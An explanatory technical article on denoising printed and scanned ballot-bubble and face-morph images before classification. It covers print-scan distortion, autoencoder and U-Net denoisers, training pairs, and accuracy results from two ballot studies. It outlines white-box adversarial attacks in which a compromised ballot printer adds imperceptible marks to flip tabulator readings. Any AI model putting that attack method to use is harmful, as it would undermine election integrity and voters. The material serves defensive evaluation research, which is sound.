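# Denoising printed and scanned images before classification, and how far this defends against adversarial examples

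## What printing and scanning do to an image, and why a classifier suffers

Denoising before classification is a technique for images that reach a classifier in worse condition than the images it was trained on. An image classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples, usually digital files, to assign each image to one of a fixed set of classes. In some uses, the images it later receives have been printed and scanned, which changes their tone, sharpness and fine texture. A denoiser is a second network, placed in front of the classifier, that takes the degraded image and outputs an estimate of the original. Denoisers also interest security researchers because they might remove the small changes an attacker makes to an image so that a classifier gets it wrong while a person notices nothing.

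Printing and scanning can greatly increase a classifier's error rate. In *Printed and Scanned*, Paulo, Proença and Neves (2026) tested eight programs, all trained only on digital images, that detect face morphs, which are portraits blended from two or more people's faces so that each person can use the same passport. They printed and scanned 5,687 photographs and measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common. The average rose from 11.00 per cent on the digital files to about 42 per cent on the scans, close to the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. One detector went from 5.10 to 77.51 per cent, which means that its scores mostly ranked genuine photographs and morphs in the wrong order. Scanning at 600 dots per inch instead of 300 made almost no difference to the average.

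### The ballot bubble

The running example will be a simpler task, reading marks on paper ballots. Most voters in the United States mark paper ballots by filling in small ovals called bubbles, and a machine called a tabulator must decide whether each bubble is blank or marked. Two studies with several authors in common trained classifiers for this decision: *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) and *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026). Each input is a grey image of 40 by 50 pixels, so the classifier receives 2,000 numbers between 0 (black) and 255 (white). At 200 dots per inch, the image covers a fifth of an inch by a quarter of an inch of paper. The models ranged from a linear classifier with 2,001 parameters to transformer networks with more than 56 million. Nearly all of them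 classify empty and fully filled bubbles easily, but have more difficulty with marginal marks, such as ticks, crosses and the small traces of a resting pen.

In both studies, the attacker has compromised a company that prints ballots. The printer adds marks to blank bubbles, too faint for a voter to notice, so that the tabulator reads a vote where the voter left none. Both teams attacked common research models they had trained themselves, not the model of any deployed tabulator.

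### From file to paper and back

The print-and-scan chain is everything that happens between the digital image and the image the classifier receives. For a blank bubble, it begins when the researchers lay the bubble out with others on a letter-sized page (up to 96 bubbles per page in the study by Kamal and colleagues) and print the page on an office laser printer. A monochrome laser printer can only print black dots or leave the paper bare, so it imitates grey by dithering, which means printing the dots in patterns that the eye blends into a shade.

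Mahmood and colleagues printed at 1,200 dots per inch and scanned at 200, so each scanned pixel covers a square of 6 by 6 printer dots. If the printer filled each square separately, it could produce only 37 shades, from no dots to 36, compared with 256 in the file. Neighbouring shades would be about 7 grey levels apart, so a change of 4 levels in the file would either vanish or be rounded up to a whole dot. Practical dithering methods can pass the rounding error on to nearby pixels, which keeps the average shade of an area roughly right but loses the exact value of each pixel.

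The dots also tend to print larger than intended, an effect called dot gain, and the paper scatters light around them. Mahmood and colleagues found that their bubbles were visibly darker and noisier after printing and scanning than in the original files.

Next the scanner pulls the sheet past its sensors. The sheet's speed varies, which stretches the raw image unevenly, and the sensors add noise. The scanner may also adjust contrast according to what else is on the page, so the grey value of a pixel in one bubble can depend partly on the bubbles around it. Kamal and colleagues had this problem with sheets that held only empty bubbles. They therefore mixed blank and filled bubbles on every sheet and printed a black bar at the bottom so that the scanner could calibrate its brightness and contrast.

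To find the bubble again, software then undoes the stretch and aligns the scan with the digital original, a step called registration. Kamal and colleagues used an affine transformation for this, which can shift, rotate, scale and shear the page. Mahmood and colleagues also corrected tones with a calibration profile made for their scanner. Last, the software cuts out the 40 by 50 pixels where the bubble should be. Any remaining misalignment shifts the oval's thin outline, and moving an image by a fraction of a pixel blurs it by averaging neighbouring values. Mahmood and colleagues judged that their own registration and cropping added no substantial error, so the printer's dots and limited range of tones are the most likely main sources of error. Older or dirtier paper adds further defects. *Descanning* (2024), a study of scanned colour pages, lists stains, crumpling and the reverse side showing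 through.

Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni (2019), in *Face morphing detection in the presence of printing/scanning and heterogeneous image sources*, used a compact model of the pixel changes to imitate printed and scanned passport photographs. Slightly simplified, it reads:

Ĩ = K[ I ∗ τ + edge noise ] · s, with K(v) = ω(v − β₁)^γ + β₂ + N(v)

I is the digital image and Ĩ the scanned one. The term I ∗ τ is the image after the combined blur of printer and scanner, the edge noise is random and strongest near edges, and s samples the result into pixels. In K, the scanner's tone response, ω sets contrast, γ bends the middle tones, β₁ and β₂ shift the values, and N is further noise that is usually stronger in dark areas. The blur consists of two filters in a row, each 3 by 3 pixels with a standard deviation of 1.2. After both filters, an isolated dark pixel keeps about 12 per cent of its contrast,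 and the rest spreads to its neighbours. With tone settings chosen to resemble professionally printed photographs, a middle grey of 128 lightens to near 181, whereas the ballot bubbles came back darker. The tone shift therefore depends on the machines and settings, but fine detail is lost in both cases.

A classifier loses accuracy on printed and scanned images because its weights fit the statistics of the files it trained on. The linear model multiplies each of the 2,000 pixel values by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and classifies the bubble as marked if the total falls on one side of zero. Suppose printing darkens every pixel by a small amount d. The total then moves by d times the sum of all the weights, and if that sum is not close to zero, darkening too slight to matter to a person can push the total across zero. Darkening also makes a blank bubble look more like a filled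 one. Deeper networks have no such simple formula, but they too depend on textures and edges that printing and scanning change. The morph detector that failed worst in the tests by Paulo and colleagues relied on frequency patterns in the image, and they point out that printer dots and scanner resampling disturb those same frequencies. Without a denoiser, the accuracy of the ballot models of Mahmood and colleagues fell from over 99 per cent in most cases to under 90 per cent.

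### Autoencoders and U-Nets

Both ballot teams put a denoiser between the cropped scan and the classifier. Mahmood and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network whose encoder shrinks the image in steps and whose decoder expands it back to full size. Their encoder halves the image's height and width three times, reducing 40 by 50 pixels to a grid of about 5 by 6 positions with 8 numbers at each, or roughly 240 numbers in place of 2,000. These are too few to record every speck of toner. Training adjusts the network's weights to keep the information that best helps rebuild the target image, namely the oval, its position and the presence of ink. As a result, their denoised bubbles also look slightly blurred.

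Kamal and colleagues used a U-Net, a type of autoencoder first developed for segmenting biomedical images. It has the same two halves, plus direct connections from each encoder stage to the decoder stage of matching size. These connections let fine detail bypass the narrow middle, so the output can stay sharp. They can also carry any fine detail in the input, including detail that an attacker added, unless training has taught the network to suppress it.

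### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes adversarial examples as modified inputs that resemble the original sample but change the model's prediction to one the attacker wants. The usual way to make one is to solve an optimisation problem:

maximise L(x + δ, y; θ) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The clean image is x, its correct class is y, and the model's weights are θ. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for the change δ that maximizes the loss without exceeding the perturbation budget ε. The subscript p denotes the norm, or measure of size, applied to the change. The table gives the sizes of two changes to a bubble image under the four norms used in the ballot studies, with pixel values rescaled from 0 to 1. The last column lists the budgets at which Kamal and colleagues counted an attack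 as imperceptible, after asking six election security experts to look at printed samples.

| Norm | What it measures | One pixel turned from white to black | All 2,000 pixels darkened by 0.01 | Budget in Kamal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | Number of changed pixels | 1 | 2,000 | 1 |
| l1 | Sum of the sizes of all changes | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| l2 | Square root of the sum of squared changes | 1 | 0.45 | 2 |
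| l-infinity | Largest change to any pixel | 1 | 0.01 | 0.063 (16/255) |

The single black pixel exceeds only the l-infinity limit, and the even darkening exceeds only the l0 limit. The norms allow different kinds of change, and a model that withstands attacks under one norm may fail under another. Kamal and colleagues tested several norms for that reason, and because nobody knew which kind of change would best survive printing.

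To solve the optimisation problem directly, the attacker needs the model's internals. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has the training data, the network's structure and all its weights. The attacker can use the weights to compute the gradient, which shows whether lightening or darkening each pixel raises the loss, and by how much. The attack changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss, trims the change to fit the budget, and repeats. Both ballot teams consider white-box access realistic for elections, because the federal guidelines for voting equipment require manufacturers to disclose how their machines read a mark.

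Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that it classifies correctly. If an attacker perturbs 500 blank bubbles and the model still calls 450 of them blank, robust accuracy is 90 per cent. That would be an excellent score in most research on image classifiers, but the remaining errors could change the result of a close election. Mahmood and colleagues consider a two-candidate race with a two-point margin in which 12 per cent of voters leave the contest blank. Suppose there are 1,000 ballots, with 450 for the leader, 430 for the rival and 120 blank, and every ballot carries an adversarial bubble for the rival. If the tabulator misreads one in ten of these bubbles, the rival gains 12 votes from the blank ballots, and 45 of the leader's ballots are flagged as having two marks. If three in ten of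 those 45 voters submit the ballot anyway, as Mahmood and colleagues assume for illustration, the leader loses 13 or 14 votes, and the rival wins by about 442 to 436.

### Repair and defence

A denoiser can repair unintended distortion, such as toner dots, blur and a darker page, or defend against an adversary by removing a change made to mislead the classifier. The two kinds of change may look alike in a single image, since both are faint irregularities in grey, but the two uses need different tests.

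Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, state the difference formally. For a classifier f and a set C of ordinary corruptions c, such as blur or sensor noise, they define corruption robustness as an average over the corruptions as they occur in the world:

E over c from C of [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

Adversarial robustness is a minimum over every change within a budget b:

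min over ‖δ‖ₚ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y )

A classifier can do well on average and still fail in the worst case. Suppose the linear bubble classifier's 2,000 weights all have the same size w, some positive and some negative, and every pixel changes by the same small amount ε. If the direction of each change is random, most of the effects cancel, and the total typically moves by about εw times the square root of 2,000, or 45εw. If an attacker who knows the weights chooses the directions, nothing cancels and the total moves by 2,000εw, about 45 times as far, even though the l-infinity size of the change is the same. A test on printed but unattacked bubbles includes only accidental changes. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) reviews earlier proofs that a deep network can also be robust to random noise and still be vulnerable to adversarial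 attack.

A repair network trains on pairs, with the scan as input and the digital original as target, and Mahmood and colleagues trained their denoiser without adversarial examples. A network that perfectly reversed the effects of printing and scanning would output the file that was sent to the printer. In the ballot threat, whoever prints the ballots is the attacker, so that file already contains the adversarial pattern and the classifier would receive the attack at full strength. Any protection has to come from imperfect recovery, either because printing and scanning destroy the pattern permanently or because the denoiser removes it along with the toner dots.

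Wei and colleagues note that physical conditions can weaken an adversarial perturbation or cancel it altogether. A denoising autoencoder may do the same, since one that blurs a bubble will also blur faint marks. But high accuracy on clean scans does not show that either effect occurs. That requires tests on attacked images, including adaptive attacks, in which the attacker designs the perturbation to account for the denoiser.

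A classifier can also become steadier under ordinary distortions without reliably resisting adversarial examples. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested Adversarial Logit Pairing, a training method meant to stop adversarial examples, after other researchers had found ways around it. The method still made the classifier substantially steadier under ordinary noise, blur and small movements of the image.

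## Making the training pairs and training the denoiser

A denoiser for printed images is trained on pairs, each with a scan as the input and its digital original as the target. The network has no built-in model of toner dots or scanner noise, so it learns everything about printing from these pairs, including any errors in them. If the image sits one pixel too far to the left in every scanned crop, the network learns to shift printed images one pixel to the right.

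### From bubble images to printed pairs

The table compares how the two ballot teams made their printed pairs, from page layout to cropping. The last step is to match each cropped bubble with its digital original.

| Step | Mahmood and colleagues | Kamal and colleagues | Faults the choices guard against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Grid, bubbles half an inch apart | Up to 96 bubbles a page, blank and filled ones shuffled | Crops that catch a neighbouring bubble; contrast that differs between blank and filled bubbles |
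| Printing | HP LaserJet 3010 series, 1,200 dots per inch | HP LaserJet Pro MFP 3101fdw | Uneven sampling of printer dots (2025 study, by its choice of resolutions) |
| Scanning | Fujitsu 7600, greyscale, 200 dots per inch | Ricoh Fujitsu fi-7160, saved as TIFF files | The same |
| Tones | Calibration profile for the scanner | Black bar at the foot of each page | Scanner tone errors; contrast that changes from page to page |
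| Alignment | Registration to the page before printing | Correlation-based alignment with an affine transformation | Shifted, rotated or stretched pages |
| Cropping | Known bubble positions | Positions computed from page and bubble dimensions | Crops that miss the bubble |

The printing and scanning resolutions in the 2025 study have a whole-number ratio of 6 to 1. Scanning at 250 dots per inch would make the ratio 4.8, and the edges of the scanned pixels would fall at different places within the printer's dots. An even grey could then have a faint beat pattern in the scan, which the denoiser would have to learn to remove. Kamal and colleagues do not give a resolution in their description of printing and scanning.

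To correct the tones, Mahmood and colleagues scanned a standard calibration sheet, a card of patches whose true colours are known. They then used the program Argyll to build an ICC profile, a table that converts the scanner's readings into standard values. The profile corrects the scanner but not the printer, so their bubbles were still darker than the originals after scanning.

Kamal and colleagues took steps to counter automatic contrast adjustment. If a scanner stretches the tones of each page so that the darkest point becomes 0 and the lightest 255, a grey speck of 230 stays at 230 on a page with a black bar, but becomes 214 on a page of blank bubbles whose darkest point is an outline at 100. This difference of 16 levels is as large as the l-infinity budget that their panel of election experts judged imperceptible. Shuffling the bubbles also helps training, because if blank and filled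 bubbles were on separate sheets, the scanner could stretch the two classes differently, and the denoiser would learn a different correction for each.

### Aligning the scan

Small alignment errors matter because the page is large compared with the outline of a bubble. At 200 dots per inch, a letter-sized page is 1,700 pixels wide and 2,200 high. A 0.1 per cent error in vertical scale moves the bottom of the page by about 2 pixels, and a rotation of 0.1 degrees shifts the right edge vertically by about 3 pixels relative to the left.

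The affine transformation in the 2026 study has six adjustable numbers. It sends the point (x, y) on one page to the point (u, v) on the other:

u = a₁x + a₂y + a₃, v = a₄x + a₅y + a₆

To choose the six numbers, Kamal and colleagues used Enhanced Correlation Coefficient alignment, a method available in the image-processing library OpenCV. The software repeatedly adjusts the transformation to increase the correlation between the original page r and the transformed scan s:

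ρ = Σ(rᵢ − r̄)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σ(rᵢ − r̄)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² )

The sums run over the pixels, and r̄ and s̄ are the average pixel values of the two pages. Subtracting the averages cancels a uniform darkening, and dividing by the spread of the values cancels a uniform loss of contrast. This suits printed pages because a darker scan would differ from its original in almost every pixel even at perfect alignment, but the correlation would still be close to 1.

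Alignment can also start from landmarks. Mahmood and colleagues describe registration as matching a group of geometric features on the scan with the same features on a reference page. *Words as Geometric Features* (2025), a study of document alignment, describes this as the traditional approach, in which software finds keypoints, edges or textures and uses them to compute a transformation, such as a homography, which can also correct perspective. The study notes that these methods often need the original document, which may be unavailable. Here the researchers have the original because they made the page themselves.

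A sheet-fed scanner introduces little perspective, so an affine transformation can correct most of the geometric distortion. But it applies the same stretch to the whole page, so it cannot fully correct a sheet that speeds up halfway through the scanner. Some bubbles on such a page will remain slightly out of place even after the best affine alignment.

Cropping and matching are then simple, because the page-layout software sets the position of each bubble. VoterCenter's *busting-the-ballot*, the code repository for the 2025 study, has one script for building the pages, another for aligning each scan with the original page, and a third for extracting the bubbles. If the researchers shuffle the bubbles, they must also save the order. A mistake there would pair a scan with the wrong original, and the network would learn to draw a filled bubble when given a blank one.

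### The public dataset

Researchers can train a similar denoiser without printing anything by using the UConn Voter Center's public dataset, *Voting Bubbles with Marginal Marks* (2026). It includes greyscale and colour digital images, and printed-and-scanned versions of many of them. The greyscale scans come from the same printer and scanner models that Kamal and colleagues used.

| Images | Digital, in each of greyscale and colour | Printed, greyscale | Printed, colour |
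|---|---|---|---|
| Training: blank and filled bubbles | 28,589 | 2,000 | None |
| Training: combined with synthetic marginal marks | 42,679 | 42,679 | None |
| Validation: blank and filled bubbles | 7,137 | 2,000 | None |
| Validation: synthetic marginal marks | 3,515 | 3,515 | None |
| Validation: combined | 10,652 | 10,652 | 10,652 |

At 96 bubbles a page, the combined greyscale training set alone would fill at least 445 sheets. The dataset has printed colour images for validation but none for training, so anyone who wants to train a colour denoiser must still print the training images.

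To make the marginal marks, the Center used a computer to draw pen rests, ticks, crosses and two kinds of scribble on blank bubbles. Pen rests count as empty and the other marks as filled. Researchers then sorted the marks by brightness and labelled 100 of each type by hand, starting with the lowest pixel intensities for pen rests, ticks and crosses and with the highest for scribbles. They moved some ticks and crosses to the empty class because these were too light or ambiguous to count as votes. The boundary between the two classes therefore falls among the faint marks, which printing and denoising are most likely to change.

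The new dataset replaces UConn Voter Center's *Voting Bubbles with Swatches*, which accompanied the 2025 study. The earlier version had 42,679 blank and filled bubbles, plus 423,703 artificial images called swatches. Each swatch spread random noise over the bubble while keeping the total light the same, which placed it near an optical scanner's decision boundary. Swatches look little like marks a voter would draw. The earlier version's description lists no printed copies, so that version does not supply the pairs Mahmood and colleagues used to train their denoiser.

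In both versions, the "digital originals" are scans. The Center cut them from scanned Connecticut ballots that a commercial company had printed and people had partly filled in. The printed image in each pair has therefore been printed and scanned twice, and its target still contains noise from the first time. In the printed set, a filled bubble is a laser-printed picture of pen ink, whereas a voter puts fresh ink on a ballot that is already printed. A denoiser trained on these pairs is therefore trained on no examples of fresh ink on laser-printed paper.

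### The 2025 autoencoder, layer by layer

Mahmood and colleagues built their denoiser from convolutions, max pooling and transposed convolutions. A convolution slides a small grid of weights over the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Several grids produce several output images, called channels, and each channel can respond to a different pattern, such as an edge or a speck. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each 2-by-2 square, which halves the height and width. A transposed convolution multiplies each value by a grid of weights and adds the results into a larger image. After every convolution and every transposed convolution except the last, a function called ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

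The table shows how a greyscale bubble passes through the network. The numbers of weights and biases follow from the grid sizes and channel counts reported in the 2025 study. A bias is a constant that a layer adds to each output channel.

| Layer | Output after the layer and any pooling (height × width × channels) | Weights | Biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 40 × 50 × 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Convolution, 3 × 3, then pooling | 20 × 25 × 32 | 288 | 32 |
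| Convolution, 3 × 3, then pooling | 10 × 12 × 16 | 4,608 | 16 |
| Convolution, 3 × 3, then pooling | 5 × 6 × 8 | 1,152 | 8 |
| Transposed convolution, 3 × 3 | 11 × 13 × 8 | 576 | 8 |
| Transposed convolution, 2 × 2 | 22 × 26 × 16 | 512 | 16 |
| Transposed convolution, 2 × 2 | 44 × 52 × 32 | 2,048 | 32 |
| Transposed convolution, 3 × 3 | 42 × 50 × 1 | 288 | 1 |
| Total | | 9,472 | 113 |

The second convolution, for example, has 32 input channels and 16 output channels. Each input-output pair has its own grid of 9 weights, so the layer has 32 × 16 × 9 = 4,608 weights. The whole network has 9,585 trainable parameters, about a third of the 28,818 in the study's smallest convolutional classifier.

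Mahmood and colleagues leave out some details needed to rebuild the network. They list no padding for the first convolution, which would mean that the image shrinks slightly at its edges. But their stated output of 42 by 50 pixels is possible only if the encoder's convolutions add a one-pixel border on each side and the last layer trims one pixel from each side. The program then removes the first and last rows to return the image to 40 by 50.

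Each of the 240 numbers at the narrowest point depends on a patch of at most 22 by 22 input pixels. That is large enough to tell how dark and grainy a region is, or whether part of the oval runs through it. Because the middle is so narrow, the network cannot return every digital image unchanged, however long it trains.

### What the U-Net adds

The direct connections in a U-Net, usually called skip connections, remove this limit. If the 2025 autoencoder had a skip connection after its first convolution, its decoder would receive 40 × 50 × 32 = 64,000 additional numbers at full resolution. The decoder could then use the narrow middle to identify the kind of mark in the bubble and the skip connection to place the edges correctly.

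A skip connection also makes it easy for a U-Net to copy its input. This helps with digital images, which should pass through unchanged, but it makes the U-Net depend more on its training pairs than the small autoencoder does. Liao and colleagues had already used a U-Net to clean adversarial images in 2018, but they did not print the images.

Kamal and colleagues report only that their denoiser is a U-Net autoencoder trained on digital images and on printed and scanned ones. They do not give the loss, the learning rate, or the number of stages, channels, epochs or pairs. They also do not explain how they handled the image width of 50 pixels, which can be halved evenly only once.

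Most importantly, they do not specify whether the digital images served as inputs in identity pairs or only as targets for the printed images. The two arrangements would train different denoisers, since only the first teaches the network to leave an unprinted image unchanged.

### The 2025 training recipe

Mahmood and colleagues describe their training more fully. They used 10,000 printed pairs and 10,000 identity pairs, in which the input and target are the same digital image. Training lasted 100 epochs, or complete passes through the data, so the network processed two million pairs. The learning rate, which scales each adjustment to the weights, stayed at 0.001. They do not name the optimisation method or state how many pairs went into each adjustment.

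The training loss was the mean squared error. In this section, y stands for the image that enters the denoiser, x for the target image and g(y) for the denoiser's output. For n pairs of 2,000 pixels each, the loss is:

L = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/2000) Σⱼ ( g(yᵢ)ⱼ − xᵢⱼ )²

The index i runs over the pairs and j over the pixels. The formula includes neither the class labels nor the classifier. An error in the blank paper at the corner of the image counts as much as an equal error inside the oval, where it might change a vote.

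The pairs contained no adversarial examples, so they did not train the network to distinguish an attacker's pattern from any other faint detail. Whether the network removes such a pattern depends on how closely the pattern resembles the printing noise in the pairs.

### Why squared error produces blur

Printing destroys information, so several different originals can produce the same scan. The network must still return a single image. Consider one pixel, and let a be the value that the network outputs there when its input is y. Let m = E[x | y] be the average value of that pixel over all the originals that could have produced y, weighted by how likely each one is. The expected squared error is then:

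E[ (x − a)² | y ] = E[ (x − m)² | y ] + (m − a)²

This follows from writing x − a as (x − m) + (m − a) and expanding the square. The middle term is 2(m − a) · E[x − m | y], which is zero because m is the average of x given y. The first term on the right does not depend on the output a, and the second is smallest when a = m. The best output under squared error is therefore the average of the plausible originals, pixel by pixel.

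A denoiser trained to minimize squared error tends to blur details that the scan leaves uncertain, because its best prediction is the average of the possible originals, and the average of several sharp images is usually blurred. Suppose the original contains a black line one pixel wide, and the scan leaves it equally likely to be in column 5 or column 6. Black is 0 and white is 1. A network that draws a sharp line in column 5 is exactly right half the time and wrong by 1 in both columns the other half, so its squared error is 0 or 2, with an average of 1. A network that paints both columns mid-grey is always wrong by 0.5 in each column, for a squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Training therefore pushes the network towards the grey smear, even though it never matches the original.

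Misaligned pairs create this kind of uncertainty even when the printing is good. Suppose the remaining alignment error moves each crop one pixel to the left, one pixel to the right or not at all, with equal probability. If the originals also vary in position, the scan doesn't show which shift occurred. The network's best output then spreads a black line one pixel wide over three pixels, each with a third of the contrast. On white paper with a value of 255, those pixels have a value of 170, where the original line was 0. More training on the same kind of pairs only brings the network closer to this blurred average.

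If the shift is the same in every printed pair, the network can instead learn to reverse it, so printed images come out sharp but displaced. It learns from the identity pairs to leave digital images where they are. Subtracting the output from a correctly placed original would show the error as a light edge on one side of the oval and a dark edge on the other.

### How faint strokes disappear

Blur is mostly harmless when the bubble is clearly blank or clearly filled. Faint marks are more vulnerable, because a thin stroke may print as a few scattered dots that look like stray toner. Suppose a scan contains such dots, and among the training pairs that look like this, 10 per cent had a real stroke with a value of 153 and 90 per cent had white paper at 255. The best output under squared error is:

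0.1 × 153 + 0.9 × 255 ≈ 245

If the stroke was real, its contrast with the paper has fallen from 102 levels to about 10. Using the absolute error instead of the squared error would erase the stroke, because the best output would then be the median of the plausible originals, which in this case is plain white.

A denoiser learns how common each kind of stroke is from its training set. Synthetic marginal marks make up about a third of the combined training set in the 2026 dataset. Mahmood and colleagues call their 10,000 printed examples "bubbles" and do not state whether any had marginal marks. If none did, faint dots in the training scans were always printing noise, and training would have taught the network to erase them.

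The training loss is a poor indicator of this failure. If the denoiser completely erases a tick that covers 40 of the 2,000 pixels and is 0.2 darker than the paper, this adds only 40 × 0.2² / 2,000 = 0.0008 to the mean squared error. Making the whole image too light by 0.03, or about 8 grey levels, would add slightly more, 0.0009, although few people would notice. The average loss can therefore be low even when the denoiser erases a vote, so researchers need to check each type of mark separately. The validation set allows this because it includes 703 examples of each of its five types of marginal mark.

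### Training on printed and digital images together

Identity pairs change the best output, because the network does not receive a label that identifies its input as printed or digital. For a digital input, the target is simply y. For a printed one, the best estimate is the average of the originals that could have produced the scan. Since the input may be of either kind, the best output weights the two answers by their probabilities:

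g(y) = P(printed | y) · E[x | y, printed] + P(digital | y) · y

This follows from the earlier result, because the optimum is still E[x | y], but with the average now taken over both kinds of pair. To produce it, the network must in effect estimate whether its input was printed, although no layer outputs this estimate separately. It can base the estimate on dot patterns, overall darkness and the noise along edges. It applies the full correction when the evidence for printing is strong, applies a partial correction when the evidence is uncertain, and leaves the image nearly unchanged when the input is clearly digital.

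The probability that an input was printed also depends on the mix of training pairs. By Bayes' rule, the odds of printed against digital are:

odds = (printed pairs ÷ identity pairs) × (how common y is among printed inputs ÷ how common y is among digital inputs)

With 10,000 pairs of each kind, as in the 2025 study, the first factor is 1, so only the appearance of the image matters. With 10,000 printed pairs and 1,000 identity pairs, the first factor would be 10. The following table shows the effect on a pixel with a value of 230, assuming the correct restoration is 250 if the image was printed.

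| Appearance of the input | Best output with 10,000 identity pairs | Best output with 1,000 identity pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times as common among printed images | 248 | 250 |
| Equally common among both | 240 | 248 |
| 9 times as common among digital images | 232 | 241 |

The bottom row shows the effect of too few identity pairs. The input looks digital, and a network trained on equal numbers of the two kinds of pair would change the pixel by only 2 levels. With a tenth as many identity pairs, the network would make the same pixel about 11 levels lighter. Digital images would then come out too pale, or the denoiser would erase faint marks that are present in the file. Adding identity pairs also has a drawback, because the network then corrects printed images less when they happen to look clean.

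These formulas describe an ideal network with unlimited data. A network with 9,585 parameters can only approximate them, and its narrow middle prevents it from copying a digital input exactly. The formulas also apply only to inputs that could occur in the training data. An adversarial image may resemble neither the digital nor the printed examples, in which case the training objective does not determine the network's output.

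### Pairs from a single printer

In the formula for mixed training, "printed" means printed by the machine that made the training pairs. The greyscale prints in the 2026 dataset come from one printer model and one scanner model, and Mahmood and colleagues also list one of each. Suppose the training printer turns a grey of 220 into 200, so the denoiser learns to raise 200 to 220. If a second printer turns 240 into 200, the denoiser still raises it to 220, which is 20 levels too dark.

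Training on both printers helps, but it works fully only if the network can distinguish the printers from their scans. If it can't, and the printers are equally common, the best output for an input of 200 is 230, which is wrong by 10 levels for each printer. If their dot patterns differ, the network can learn a separate correction for each. A fair test would keep one printer out of training, because testing on new pages from a familiar printer doesn't measure how well the denoiser handles an unfamiliar one.

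This matters for ballots because they are printed on different kinds of machine. Mahmood and colleagues note that commercial offset printing is less noisy than laser printing, but that municipalities that run out of ballots print more on ordinary machines, and a tabulator has to read both. A denoiser trained on laser prints might leave the tones of a clean offset print uncorrected, as if it were a digital image, or lighten them as if a laser printer had darkened them. *Print and Scan Simulation for Adversarial Attacks on Printed Images*, by Purnekar, Tondi and colleagues, simulates the print-and-scan chain for attacks. Such a simulation could also supply training pairs for more kinds of printer without using paper, but the denoiser would learn any errors in the simulation too.

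## Measuring accuracy on ordinary printed images

The basic test of a denoiser uses images without adversarial changes. Researchers print and scan a set of labelled images, classify the scans with and without the denoiser, and count the errors. They also run the digital originals through the denoiser, because it may degrade images that have no print or scan noise.

### The 2025 autoencoder

Mahmood and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 bubbles, half blank and half filled, with no marginal marks. They used four classifiers trained on digital images: a linear support vector machine (SVM), a small convolutional network called SimpleCNN, a deeper one called ResNet-20, and a transformer called Twins. The table gives their accuracy in per cent. The last column gives the share of errors on printed images that the denoiser removed. For example, ResNet-20's errors fell from 236 to 4, so the share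 is (236 − 4) / 236, or 98 per cent.

| Model | Digital, no denoiser | Digital, with denoiser | Printed, no denoiser | Printed, with denoiser | Errors on printed images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 93.7 | 91.3 | 80.6 | 92.4 | 61% |
| SimpleCNN | 100.0 | 100.0 | 75.0 | 100.0 | 100% |
| ResNet-20 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 76.4 | 99.6 | 98% |
| Twins | 100.0 | 100.0 | 85.5 | 100.0 | 100% |

SimpleCNN, ResNet-20 and Twins made no errors on the digital originals, so all their errors on the scans came from printing and scanning. The denoiser removed nearly all of these errors. The SVM misclassified 63 of the digital originals. Printing and scanning raised its errors to 194, and the denoiser reduced them to 76, removing 118 of the 131 added errors, or 90 per cent. Even a perfect denoiser would have left 63 errors, because it would only have restored the digital originals.

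Denoising the digital images raised the SVM's errors from 63 to 87 and ResNet-20's from 0 to 2. This matters in practice because the "digital" images are themselves scans of commercially printed ballots, so passing every ballot through the denoiser would introduce these extra errors.

Most of the remaining errors were probably false votes, meaning blank bubbles read as marked. In a separate check on 500 blank bubbles, the SVM was right 87.4 per cent of the time before printing and 84.8 per cent after printing and denoising. That is 63 and 76 errors, the same as its totals on the full 1,000. The matching counts suggest that the 500 are the blank half of the larger set, in which case all the SVM's errors were false votes. ResNet-20 made 3 errors on the 500 printed and denoised blanks. SimpleCNN, Twins, VGG-16 (a deep convolutional network) and CaiT (a second transformer) made none.

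A test with equal numbers of blank and filled bubbles gives too little weight to false votes, since most bubbles on a ballot are blank. About 83 per cent of the bubbles in the collection that supplied the 1,000 test images were blank. With that mix, an SVM that misreads 15.2 per cent of blank bubbles and no filled ones would be about 87 per cent accurate, rather than the 92.4 per cent it scores on the balanced test.

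Mahmood and colleagues do not state whether they kept the test bubbles out of the 10,000 printed pairs that trained the denoiser. Overlap would probably matter little, because a network with 9,585 parameters cannot memorize 10,000 images of 2,000 pixels each. A bigger gap is that neither ballot study reports a simple baseline, such as lightening every pixel by the same amount. The scans were darker than the originals, so this might have removed many of the errors without any network.

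### The 2026 U-Net

Kamal and colleagues tested their U-Net with four newly trained classifiers. The table gives accuracy on printed and scanned images as a percentage, along with the number of errors per 1,000 images.

| Model | Without denoiser | With denoiser | Errors per 1,000, before and after | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 93.6 | 97.7 | 64, 23 | 64% |
| VGG-16 | 97.1 | 97.2 | 29, 28 | 3% |
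| ResNet-20 | 97.2 | 97.6 | 28, 24 | 14% |
| CaiT | 96.9 | 99.4 | 31, 6 | 81% |

VGG-16, ResNet-20 and CaiT were almost equally accurate before denoising, but only CaiT improved much. CaiT classified 99.4 per cent of the denoised images correctly, so if all three networks received the same images, the U-Net cannot have erased the information that VGG-16 and ResNet-20 needed. Some trace of the denoising, such as smoother paper or softer edges, may instead cause the two convolutional networks to misclassify images. Retraining them on denoised scans would test this. Kamal and colleagues give no accuracy for denoised digital images, so it is unknown how much their U-Net reduces accuracy on those.

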